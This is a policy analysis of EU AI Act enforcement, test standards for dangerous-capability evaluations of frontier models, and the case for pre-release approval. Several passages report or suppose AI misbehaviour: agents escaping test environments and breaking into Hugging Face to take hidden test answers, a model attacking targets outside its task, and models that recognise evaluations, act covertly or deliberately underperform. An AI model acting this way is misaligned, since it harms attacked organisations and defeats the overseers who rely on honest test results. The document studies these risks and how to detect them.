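Suppose a company rents a model from another developer and sells software that uses it to read nurses' notes in an emergency department and suggest which patients a doctor should see first. Annex III lists patient triage, but the software is also a medical device, and EU device law normally requires a notified body to assess software that guides diagnosis or treatment. Under the amended Article 43(3), the company must follow the device procedure, but it can prepare one technical file and one declaration for both laws.

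The company must show that the device works on real patients. Suppose its target, set in advance, is to recognise at least 95% of urgent cases. In a test with 200 urgent cases, the device recognises 190, exactly 95%. With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 91% to 97%. A notified body could reasonably find this insufficient and ask for a larger test, because at 91% the device would miss almost one urgent patient in eleven.

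Some of the risks come from renting the model. If the developer's service fails, the department needs a fallback, such as showing patients in order of arrival with a clear warning. The developer's safeguards can also interfere with care. For example, a filter against questions about toxic chemicals could block a note about a patient who has swallowed pesticide. The filter might look good in the Model Report because it reduces misuse, but it could delay treatment in the hospital. The company therefore has to test the device with the safeguards exactly as the developer supplies them.

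The notified body's powers are difficult to use when the company only rents the model. As a last resort, the notified body can demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but the company cannot provide them without the developer's cooperation, which it should secure in the written agreement. If the developer refuses, the notified body would have to deny the certificate unless it can establish conformity by other means. Annex VII also requires retraining if the training data do not meet the Act's requirements. The company cannot retrain someone else's model, so it might have to change suppliers.

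A device built on an open-weight model is easier to certify because the company can keep an unchanged copy of the model on its own machines, show the parameters to the notified body and avoid unexpected updates. These features also make the model hard to control after release.

### When one company provides both the model and the system

National authorities will normally supervise the recruitment firm and the device maker, but the AI Office supervises AI systems when the same company develops both the model and the system. The original Article 75 already gave the AI Office powers over such systems. The Omnibus made the Office's responsibility exclusive and extended it to systems and models from different companies in the same group. It also made the Office responsible for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

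If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, the AI Office would therefore supervise it, while a national authority would supervise the small firm's competing tool. Both companies could still use internal control.

The exclusive responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own models does not cover AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices, or systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. Certain systems from financial institutions, police and border authorities also stay with national supervisors.

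#### The surviving pre-market assessments

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the 19 November proposal that led to the regulation, would have had the Commission organise pre-market assessments of some systems. Article 75(1e) keeps this idea and makes the AI Office responsible for assessing and testing the high-risk systems it supervises before their release, if Article 43 requires an outside assessment. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays them directly.

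This will apply to very few systems, although it sounds like the official examination that the Commission's July press release seemed to promise. Most outside assessments concern products, and products that a company builds on its own model are excluded. Of the Annex III uses, only the three biometric ones can require a notified body. The typical case would be a company that builds an emotion recognition system on its own general-purpose model and has not fully applied harmonised standards. The rule for platforms and search engines might add a few more systems. The notified body assesses the system against the high-risk requirements, so it would not investigate whether the underlying model can help a hacker.

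#### Stronger powers over systems than over models

The Omnibus also gives the AI Office clearer powers over these systems than it has over models. The AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order access to a system. If a company refuses to cooperate, it can face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover per day. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day. Because the rules for models lack comparable detail, the AI Office may be able to put more pressure on a company over its chatbot than over the model inside it.

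The AI Office may use what it learns in this way only for the purposes of the AI Act. Those purposes include the rules for models, so evidence from a chatbot investigation could presumably support a case about the model. But this would not help much before a release, because the chatbot and its new model often launch together.

### Cybersecurity certificates and the Cyber Resilience Act

A provider can use work it has done under other laws to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Under Article 42(2), a system with a certificate or statement of conformity from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements that the certificate or statement covers. If a certificate covers logins and encryption but not manipulated inputs, the recruitment firm still has to show that its tool resists hidden instructions.

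The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate law on the security of hardware and software products. According to the European Commission, it requires manufacturers to design products securely and deal with vulnerabilities throughout the product's life, and will apply in full by the end of 2027. The new Article 42(3) of the AI Act treats a high-risk system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act.

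According to a recital, this rule applies only as far as the declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers the requirements of Article 15. A manufacturer that declares its software free of known vulnerabilities must still address poisoned data and prompt injection. The rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act before the Omnibus, and the new paragraph is meant to make it more visible, according to the same recital.

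The triage company can't use the rule because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so it has to rely on device law and the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act would normally cover a recruitment tool that employers install on their computers, but it might not cover one that runs only as a website.

Neither law offers a similar shortcut for the model. Article 42 covers only high-risk systems, so even a developer with certified data centres has to show separately that it protects the weights adequately under Article 55(1)(d). The shortcuts also leave out accuracy and robustness, the other two parts of Article 15, so a very secure tool that qualifies for them can still rank applicants badly.

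### When the rules for high-risk systems begin

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready in time. The rules will now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products under Annex I from 2 August 2028. The triage device belongs to both groups. It seems to fall under the earlier date based on the wording of the amended Article 113, though the duty to follow device law could support the later one.

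Until December 2027, the EU can enforce its rules on the most capable models but not the high-risk requirements for systems built on them. Some details of the conformity assessment procedure may change before then. By August 2027, the Commission has to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers can skip the corresponding AI Act requirements. It must also publish guidelines on combining the two sets of rules by 1 August 2027.

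Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. According to a recital, the exemption applies if at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before the deadline. The recruitment firm could launch its tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without a conformity assessment. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, so the firm would have a reason to keep the old model even if a newer one were better at ignoring hidden instructions.

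## Test standards: what exists, and what a standard would have to settle

Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This probably means a procedure that a provider writes down before a test and applies in the same way to each model, or a benchmark or cyber range that several evaluators share. An official standard is a less plausible reading, because no European standards organisation has published one for systemic risks, and every provider of a model with systemic risk would have been in breach since August 2025. On the first reading, the invented company and its rival can each have a standardised protocol and still produce scores that nobody can compare.

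### The legal effect of each instrument

Following a harmonised standard gives a provider the strongest legal protection. The EU's three recognised standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write these standards at the Commission's request. A standard takes legal effect when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Under Articles 40 and 55(2), authorities must then presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the duties it covers. The Commission explains in its FAQ that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. If a standard called for ten attempts on each test system and the invented company made ten, the AI Office would have to prove that the evaluation was still inadequate. Without a standard, the company has to show that ten attempts were enough.

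The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so a provider that met a standard on hacking tests would not be presumed to protect its model weights adequately.

The Code of Practice has less weight than a harmonised standard. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on it to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". But a recital of the Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity in the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

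This amendment left some drafting errors. Article 55(2) still refers to "an approved code of practice", although the Commission can no longer approve one. The recital explains that providers can rely on a code the Commission has found adequate, but it cites Article 54(2), which concerns representatives in the EU, and must mean Article 55(2). These errors probably matter little to signatories. The word "until" could cause more trouble. If a standard covered only hacking tests, a literal reader could conclude that providers could no longer rely on the Code for manipulation and loss of control either. It would make more sense for the standard to replace the Code only for the duties the standard covers.

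The Commission can also write technical rules itself. Under Article 41, it can adopt common specifications only if it has already requested a standard and the standards organisations have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something unsuitable. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, and a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Under Article 56(9), the Commission can also set common rules for providers' duties if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate.

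| Instrument | Effect for a provider | Position for models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (Articles 40 and 55(2)) | Presumption of conformity | None |
| Common specification (Article 41) | Presumption of conformity, with a duty to justify any departure | Unavailable until the Commission has requested a standard |
| Code of Practice (Articles 55(2) and 56) | A way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption | In use |
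| Common rules (Article 56(9)) | Rules set by the Commission | Unavailable while the Commission considers the Code adequate |
| Other adequate means (Article 55(2)) | The provider makes its own case to the Commission | Open to companies that have not signed the Code |

The Commission therefore has no quick way to prescribe a test method to providers, but it can choose its own methods when it evaluates a model under Article 92.

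### What the standards organisations are working on

MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying standards for general-purpose models because it wants to try out the Code first. Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", including, "as applicable", standards for these models. The official text of the Omnibus adds a further duty without replacing this one, though Osborne Clarke was unsure whether it had. The words "as applicable" give the Commission some room, but more than two years after the Act entered into force, the delay is becoming hard to reconcile with the article.

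Before making a request, the Commission must consult the AI Board and the advisory forum, which represents commercial and non-commercial interests. According to Uuk, the forum elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure only on 16 November 2026.

All the harmonised standards now in preparation are for high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and the European Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including cybersecurity, robustness, quality management and conformity assessment. Its request ties the requirements to a system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose model does not have. The cybersecurity standard should help the recruitment firm protect its tool against hidden instructions, but it will not give the model's developer a method for measuring hacking ability.

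Work on the standards has been slow. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to have them ready by the end of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of its active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, but lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. The duties for models never depended on standards in this way, so they could start on time without any.

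The first result was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced its reference in the Official Journal on 19 October. That was 99 days after the standard was adopted and more than five years after the committee was created. AISI estimated in February that the length of task AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 60% in 99 days.

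Outsiders can see little of how the committee works. The Commission told a complainant that JTC 21 shares its minutes with participants but cannot share them widely with the public because of data protection and copyright. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission how it would deal with deficient standards and whether it might replace them with common specifications. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more transparency on 27 November 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Secrecy would be a greater problem in a standard for models, because a committee that chose a pass mark for hacking ability would in effect be deciding how much risk the public bears.

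ETSI has published a standard on AI security, EN 304 223, which sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems. It covers protecting AI against attack, so it is more relevant to securing a model's weights than to measuring how much the model could help a hacker. The Commission addressed its AI Act standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, so a provider gains no presumption of conformity by following ETSI's standard.

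ISO and IEC have been developing a series of international standards on AI testing, numbered 42119. The Commission prefers to build on international standards where they fit, but it found that ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, did not match the Act's goals and definitions. A general guide to testing could have a similar problem, because checking that a system works as its maker intended is different from finding out what a criminal could get from a model.

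### What a usable standard would have to fix

A standard for hacking tests would have to settle at least nine points. For the invented company's test, it might do so as follows:

| Point | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Model version | Record the exact weights, instructions and filters, and repeat the test after further training |
| Tools | Test once with a reference set of tools and once with the best tools available |
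| Attempts | Make ten on each system and report all of them |
| Spending limit | Allow $500 per attempt |
| Human baseline | Time at least three experts on each system, without AI help |
| Scoring | Count refusals, broken runs and cheating separately |
| Pass threshold | Leave it to the regulator |
| Expiry | Retire the test after six months, or sooner if a model succeeds 90% of the time |
| Disclosure | Publish the method and results, give the AI Office the full logs and keep the targets secret |

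The exact model version matters because an update can change the result, as it did for Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower. With an open-weight model, a tester can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights to prove which version the test used. A tester who can reach a closed model only through an API has to rely on the provider to identify the version.

Comparing models requires the same conditions for each, but finding a model's limits requires the best tools available, so no single set of tools suits both purposes. A standard that required both kinds of run would cost more, but if a model doubled its score with better tools, the regulator would know not to put much trust in the lower score.

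Two laboratories can use the same method and still reach different verdicts. Suppose each draws 40 systems at random from a large pool and makes one attempt on each, using a model whose real success rate is 12.5%. The company's framework places a model in tier 3 if its success rate is at least 10%. Each laboratory has about a 75% chance of recording 4 or more successes, so the two will disagree on the tier about 37% of the time, even if neither makes a mistake. With 400 systems each, they would still disagree about 10% of the time. A standard should therefore require laboratories to report an uncertainty range with every score, and should set a rule for results whose range includes the threshold.

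A spending limit can reverse a test's finding. On Zero Energy, a limit of $200 would have cut off at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs, which had a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra, with a median of $168, would have completed at least half of its runs within the same limit. A regulator who saw only the capped scores might conclude that the older model was unreliable, when it was only more expensive to run. A limit in money is better than one in tokens, because attackers have budgets and different models use different numbers of tokens for the same work, though it would need regular revision as prices fall.

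A human baseline turns a score into something a non-specialist can understand, such as the hours an expert would need. It is also expensive, and AISI's own baselines are partly estimates. If experts actually needed twice as long as estimated on every task, the published task lengths would be half the true lengths, but the growth rate would be unaffected. Rough baselines are therefore good enough for following a trend, but a standard needs much better ones if a legal duty depends on whether a task takes four hours or eight. Testers may not need a baseline for a cyber range, since a complete attack is alarming however long a person would take.

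A standard would need rules for scoring interrupted runs, refusals and cheating. GPT-6 Astra's score on Zero Energy is 11 out of 11 if its interrupted run is left out, and 11 out of 12 if that run counts as a failure. Refusals can have a far larger effect. The invented model could score 12.5%, 15% or 27.5%, depending on how its refusals are treated. Cheating is even harder to score. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and took the hidden answers to their test, a program that only checked answers could have marked theirs correct. The score would then have left out the most important result, that the agents had attacked a real company.

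The pass threshold differs from the other points because measurement cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. A standards committee has no better claim to decide this than the companies do. The committee could define the scale and leave the limits to an authority that has to defend them in public.

Publishing a test's targets lets other researchers check the test, but the targets can then end up in the next model's training data. The problem is worse for targets included in a harmonised standard, because the EU's Court of Justice held in the 2024 *Public.Resource.Org* case that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies access to them. A standard should therefore describe how to build a target, how difficult it should be and how to mark the result, while an independent body keeps the targets themselves. That body could also mix in some old,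 public targets to detect memorisation. A model that solved 60% of the old targets but only 35% of equally difficult new ones would probably have memorised some solutions.

### Models that react to the test

Most test standards rely on a product, such as a lift, behaving the same way whether or not an inspector is present. But an AI model can recognise a test and change its behaviour.

In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained the models o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written set of rules against deception before acting. They then measured "covert actions", which according to The Decoder included lying, withholding information, breaking rules and deliberately underperforming in tests. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reported that such actions became roughly 30 times rarer, though serious failures remained. But the models often realised that the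 researchers were testing their alignment. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the test, and the researchers could not assume that the models would behave as well elsewhere.

Deliberate underperformance could change a test's result as easily as poor tools could. If the hypothetical model deliberately failed two of the five attacks it could complete, its score would fall from 12.5% to 7.5%, and the company could sell it to everyone.

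Testers could check whether a model hides its ability during evaluations by presenting the same task once as an evaluation and once as ordinary work, and reporting the difference in scores. They would need about 560 independent tasks under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 12.5% and 7.5% at the usual 5% significance level, far more than the company's 40 systems. The comparison also fails if the model recognises both versions as a test. A standard could therefore require other checks, such as further training to draw out hidden ability, but these would not guarantee that a low score is genuine, so the presumption of conformity should not rest on a low score alone.

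### Matching the evaluation to the risk

All these requirements would make testing slower and more expensive. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a paper from the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in *Science* in March 2026, addresses how much testing the law should demand. It starts from the conflict between managing risk effectively and leaving room for innovation. Evaluations have to provide meaningful information about a risk without placing an excessive burden on the provider. Proportionality, a binding principle of EU law, requires regulators to match their actions to their objectives. The paper proposes developing scientific methods to build this matching into the evaluations themselves.

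One way to do this is to test in stages. The invented company could start with a single attempt on each of its 40 systems, for about $6,700 at $168 an attempt, and pay for the full ten attempts on each system, about $67,000, only if the model succeeded at least once. This would save nine-tenths of the cost on weak models and almost never miss a model close to tier 3, since one with a real success rate of 12.5% would fail all 40 attempts only about 0.5% of the time. However, a model with a success rate of 2% would pass the first stage undetected about 45% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a rare success could do.

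The Code already includes a form of proportionality, since a provider can do less if its model is similarly safe or safer than one already assessed. There is a good argument for reducing the effort when a model is clearly weak or close to one that evaluators know well. The argument is much weaker for a small company with a powerful model, because an attack on a hospital does no less harm when the model's developer is small.

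The principle could also lead to more testing. If a model might attack many hospitals at once, $67,000 is very little to pay for better information. For the leading developers, the heavier burdens are probably delay and the shortage of qualified staff, so a proportionate standard should save time and staff before it saves computation. Staged testing would do that only if the first stage were reliable. Poor tools or deliberate underperformance would produce a falsely low result in the cheap first test, and the expensive one would then not be run.

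### Fixed tests or changing methods

A fixed test would let the AI Office compare models on the same scale. Providers would know in advance what they had to do, and a court could tell whether they had done it. Companies could not switch to an easier test shortly before a launch, and smaller developers could follow a public procedure instead of hiring experts to invent one.

Test methods do not stay adequate for long. Cybench and Zero Energy are already too easy for the best models. Even if a standard for models took only two years to write, much less than JTC 21 needed for its first, the tasks that models can complete would become about 34 times longer in that time, assuming their length doubles every 4.7 months. With AISI's earlier estimate of 8 months, they would become eight times longer.

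A standard would also have to address new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes one case. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, the company observed failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. It paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. A provider bound to a fixed list of tests could have passed them all without discovering these failures, so a good standard would have to require providers to add tests when new kinds of failure appear.

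As a test ages, its old tasks make strong models hard to tell apart, and its old tools or spending limits can make a dangerous model look weak. In a harmonised standard, outdated tools would be the more serious defect, because the presumption of conformity would protect a provider whose test had understated the risk. If the Commission notices the problem, it can limit the damage by publishing the reference to the standard with a restriction.

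A standard is best suited to the parts of an evaluation that change slowly: how to identify a version, report uncertainty, treat broken runs, preserve logs and look for underperformance. Evaluators could replace the tasks and tools every few months. Such a standard would make results easier to interpret, but scores from different generations of a test would be directly comparable only if evaluators ran some models on both.

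Such a changing list could not easily have the full legal effect of a harmonised standard, because the Commission has to review a standard before publishing its reference and could hardly do so every few months. A workable compromise would be a standard that gives a presumption of conformity only for how a provider conducts and documents its tests. The provider would still have to show that its choice of tasks and tools reflected the state of the art. This would give companies less certainty, but Article 55 requires methods to be up to date as well as standardised.

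### Standardising the laboratory

Another approach is to standardise the competence of testers, as ISO/IEC 17025 does for testing and calibration laboratories. A laboratory must work impartially, employ competent staff, validate its methods, estimate the uncertainty of its results and keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat a test. A national accreditation body examines the laboratory and accredits it for particular kinds of test. It can also grant a flexible scope, which lets the laboratory update its methods within a field without seeking approval each time. A flexible scope would suit AI evaluation much better than a fixed list of hacking tasks.

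Accredited laboratories also have to check their results, for instance by testing the same sample as other laboratories. Open-weight models would make good samples because every laboratory can have an identical copy. Suppose five laboratories each make 100 attempts with the same open-weight model on the same kind of network. Four report success rates between 31% and 36%, and the fifth reports 14%. Such a low result would almost never occur by chance, so the fifth laboratory probably used poor tools or made a mistake. A regulator who saw only that laboratory's report on a new closed model could not have detected the problem.

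This approach would work for providers' own testers, who do much of the testing, as well as for external evaluators. It would also fill a gap in the Code, which calls for skill and experience but does not set out how to prove them.

Laboratories can agree on a result and still be wrong. A water laboratory can check its methods on a sample with a known amount of lead, but nobody can prepare a model with a known maximum hacking ability. Five laboratories with equally weak tools could therefore agree on a figure that is far too low. Successfully testing last year's open-weight model is also limited evidence that a laboratory can test a much stronger one, especially one that can detect when it is being tested. Accreditation checks for impartiality, but the provider could still choose and pay the laboratory.

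The Commission could accept accreditation as one proof of competence in its planned criteria for external evaluators. Requiring it immediately would probably leave providers with hardly anyone to hire, because accreditation bodies would first have to recruit assessors from the small group of experts who now carry out the tests.

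## Whether the EU should approve models before release

EU law requires providers to test their most capable models but lets them release these models without permission. In the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other companies' systems, several European politicians and advisers wanted to go further. Most asked for more or better testing rather than approval. A company that only has to test its model can release it after a worrying result if it can justify the decision. Under an approval rule, it could not release the model unless an authority agreed.

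### The leaders' statement and von der Leyen's speech

On 21 September the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a short statement by European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and leaders and ministers of 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, counted 21 countries. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by then.

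The signatories call for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They include this among the safety protocols that companies should develop, so it is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. Article 55 already makes it mandatory in the EU. Independent evaluation would be a bigger change, because only the voluntary Code of Practice requires it now. If the EU wrote this demand into law, Meta could no longer rely on its own tests alone.

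The leaders also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It could call a meeting about a dangerous model, but the text would not give it, or any national authority, the power to refuse a release. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed leaders' calls at the United Nations that week for pacing and coordination, but wrote that the urgency of the situation requires practical solutions.

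In her annual State of the Union speech on 16 September, von der Leyen warned that advanced models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible", according to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). She promised to bring the main AI companies together to discuss how public authorities can help them "pace the frontier". The phrase comes from an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published four days earlier. Amodei urged competing companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities and to have outside evaluators work inside the companies, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026).

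The speech added no duty for providers. On AI risks, the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists the meeting with the companies and further work with partner countries on evaluation, verification and early warning. Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, told Soares and Jahangir that the EU still lacked clear red lines and a credible answer to what it would do if nobody could show that a system remained under meaningful human control. The second gap concerns the burden of proof. Today the Commission has to justify intervening, whereas under an approval rule the provider would have to convince the authority before release.

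### Hungary's safety teams and the scientific advice

Hungary published an informal discussion paper in October proposing a group of EU experts called the Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST). Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, said on 1 December that the experts would join companies' work while they develop and test their most advanced models (Bede, 2026). The experts would assess risks and could intervene if necessary, even by slowing or stopping the development of a model they considered risky.

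This is wider than approval before release, because FAST could act against a model that its developer never intended to sell. Its role would resemble METR's work inside Anthropic, except that FAST could stop a project. Tanács noted that Amodei had made similar proposals, but argued that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough and that governments have to address the issue. He did not explain how EU experts would get access to laboratories in California. The EU could hardly send them in without the company's consent, so it would probably have to make access a condition for selling models in Europe.

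The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, both of which advise the Commission, issued a joint statement on 16 November. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they recommend letting lower-risk applications progress faster and demanding stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments". They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it. The abstract emphasises enforcing the AI Act and keeping regulation in step with the technology, and does not mention an approval body. But deployments that are difficult to reverse would be a sensible starting point for such a body, since releasing a model's weights is extremely hard to reverse.

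### What testing by agreement achieves

Governments in the United Kingdom and the United States test models mainly with the developers' consent. In 2026, for example, such testing allowed the UK's AISI to find, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, that the model tended to attack targets outside its task. A regulator without its own testers would probably not have known this. AISI could publish the finding but could not attach conditions to the launch.

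Companies also choose each time whether to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, as Martino Lena notes, although Anthropic's own tests had put the model among its strongest in cybersecurity. A few days later, Amodei committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that either decision could have been made in good faith, but objects that the public is relying on companies' good faith for work that regulators should do.

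The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. According to Euronews' *Washington AI-biztonság felügyeletével foglalkozó kormányzati szerve vezető nélkül maradt* (2026), CAISI had no head in early November 2026, while it was moving closer to the White House. Such a body can lose influence or independence even if its agreements with the companies stay the same. The US government also has stronger tools than testing. Its temporary export controls on Anthropic's models affected foreign customers without any approval procedure.

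The companies themselves seem to prefer a US-led approach. In July, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three supported independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. Such a body could test models better than Europe can now, but the EU would depend on another government's decisions about what to share.

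### Arguments for approval

The advisers' concern about irreversible deployments applies most directly to open-weight models, because no later decision can recall a dangerous model's weights once they are public. If an authority wrongly refuses a model, the developer loses some weeks or months but can try again.

This argument for approval is stronger for open-weight models, since the provider of a closed model can restrict it within hours. It still applies to closed models, because the Zero Energy tests suggest that a model without safeguards can complete an attack in a few hours, and switching the model off afterward does not restore a hospital's systems or bring back stolen patient records.

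Supporters of stricter control also object that companies judge their own products. According to Uuk, the civil society groups behind the open letter to EU leaders objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. These groups want the Commission to verify the declarations and use all its existing powers, up to removing models from the market, rather than approve models before release.

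Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagrees, arguing that competition already gives companies an incentive to build safely, Stanciuc reported. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra gives this argument some support, because customers do not want an agent that deceives them. The incentive is much weaker when the victim is not a customer. A hospital attacked through somebody else's account cannot punish the model's developer by cancelling a subscription. Several of Zuckerberg's competitors also doubt that the market is enough. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call to slow down.

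Another argument for approval before release is that the EU already requires it for other dangerous products, such as new medicines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. The comparison with medicines is fair on possible harm but weaker on evidence, because a medicines regulator can rely on clinical trials with agreed methods, while tests of AI models cannot reliably rule out a dangerous ability.

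In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR thought the risk was probably low but could not confidently rule out misalignment. An authority that demanded proof of safety would have to refuse a model on such evidence, and would probably refuse every leading model for some years. If it accepted a best guess instead, it would approve the model, but the approval would give much less assurance than the word suggests. Anyone who proposes approval should therefore specify how certain the authority has to be.

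### Arguments against approval

Unreliable tests would produce both wrong refusals and wrong approvals. Suppose an authority reviews 150 models, 15 of which are too dangerous to release, and its tests catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly fail 10% of the others. The authority would refuse 12 dangerous models and about 14 acceptable ones, so more than half of its refusals would be mistakes. It would also approve 3 dangerous models, and their developers could present the approval to customers, and perhaps to courts, as proof of safety.

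The benefit also depends on what companies would have done anyway. If their own checks would have stopped 10 of the 15 dangerous models, the authority would prevent between 2 and 5 additional dangerous releases, depending on how many of the same models it caught. Whether that justifies 14 needless refusals depends on the harm, though it may well do so if a model could attack many hospitals at once. Martino Lena's doubt about fixed safety standards also applies, because a list of tests that lags behind the technology would raise both error rates.

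Delay is also a problem for defenders. The Commission wants European organisations to get powerful models sooner, and ENISA had to wait three months for Mythos 5 even without an approval rule. US officials and some technology executives also argue that slowing down could give China an advantage, as Soares and Jahangir noted. The EU could limit the effect on defenders by letting vetted security teams use a model during the review. The law would need an explicit exception for this, since such access can already count as placing the model on the market. The argument about China is harder to answer with an exception, but a review of a few weeks before a European launch need not stop a company from training its next model.

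Approval would also cost small developers proportionally more. If a review cost €2 million in staff, tests and lost sales, that would be 0.01% of annual turnover for a company with €20 billion in sales and 4% for one with €50 million. A high threshold would exempt most small firms, but not a small company that built a very capable model. That company should probably get public help paying for the tests rather than an easier test.

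Open-weight developers would be at a disadvantage even if the tests were free. An authority could approve a closed model on condition that only vetted customers use it, but it could not attach that condition to weights that anyone can download. It would therefore have to refuse some open-weight models that it would have approved if they were closed. These refusals would reflect a real difference in risk and would not be simply unfair, but they would still harm hospitals and public authorities that want to run a model on their own machines and avoid depending on an American provider.

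The most serious objection to an EU approval rule is that companies could release their models elsewhere first. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptics responded to von der Leyen's speech by pointing out that most leading developers are outside Europe. Release elsewhere would be especially awkward in the case of cyberattacks, because a gang in another country could attack a hospital in Lyon with a model that the EU had rejected, while the hospital's own security team could not lawfully buy it. If the weights were public, the gang would not need an account with the developer.

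A European refusal would therefore protect Europeans from cyberattacks mainly if it persuaded the company to hold back the model everywhere. Supporters can reply that the EU is a large market and that companies may prefer a single launch to separate versions and dates, although the staggered release of Mythos 5 is evidence against such a preference. An international agreement would deal with the objection better. The EU has renewed its push for one since the US midterm elections weakened President Trump, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarised. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, Stanciuc reported.

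### What an approval rule would need in law

The Commission could not introduce approval through guidelines, the Code or a delegated act, because a general ban on releasing models without permission would be an essential new rule. It would have to propose an amendment to the AI Act, and Parliament and the Council of member states would have to adopt it. In the Council this normally takes at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Only eight EU countries were among the first signatories to the September statement, and they had signed up to testing rather than approval. Lawmakers can move quickly, as they did with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took about eight months compared with more than three years for the original Act.

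If the EU required approval before release, lawmakers would have to choose who grants it. EU case law limits how much discretion they can give to an agency, so for new medicines the European Medicines Agency recommends whether to grant approval and the Commission formally decides. A similar arrangement for AI would keep the testers separate from the Commission's political and trade interests. Giving the whole task to the AI Office would be simpler, but the office would later have to investigate models it had approved. It would also need many more testers than its evaluation unit had in July.

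The threshold for approval could start from the existing category of models with systemic risk. Computation alone would be a poor trigger because it can miss distilled models. Under the Commission's approach to updates, a company could also get approval for a weak version of a model and then release a much stronger one from the same training run without new approval. The law should therefore require new approval for any release that materially increases a dangerous ability, and the regulator, not the company, should define what counts as material.

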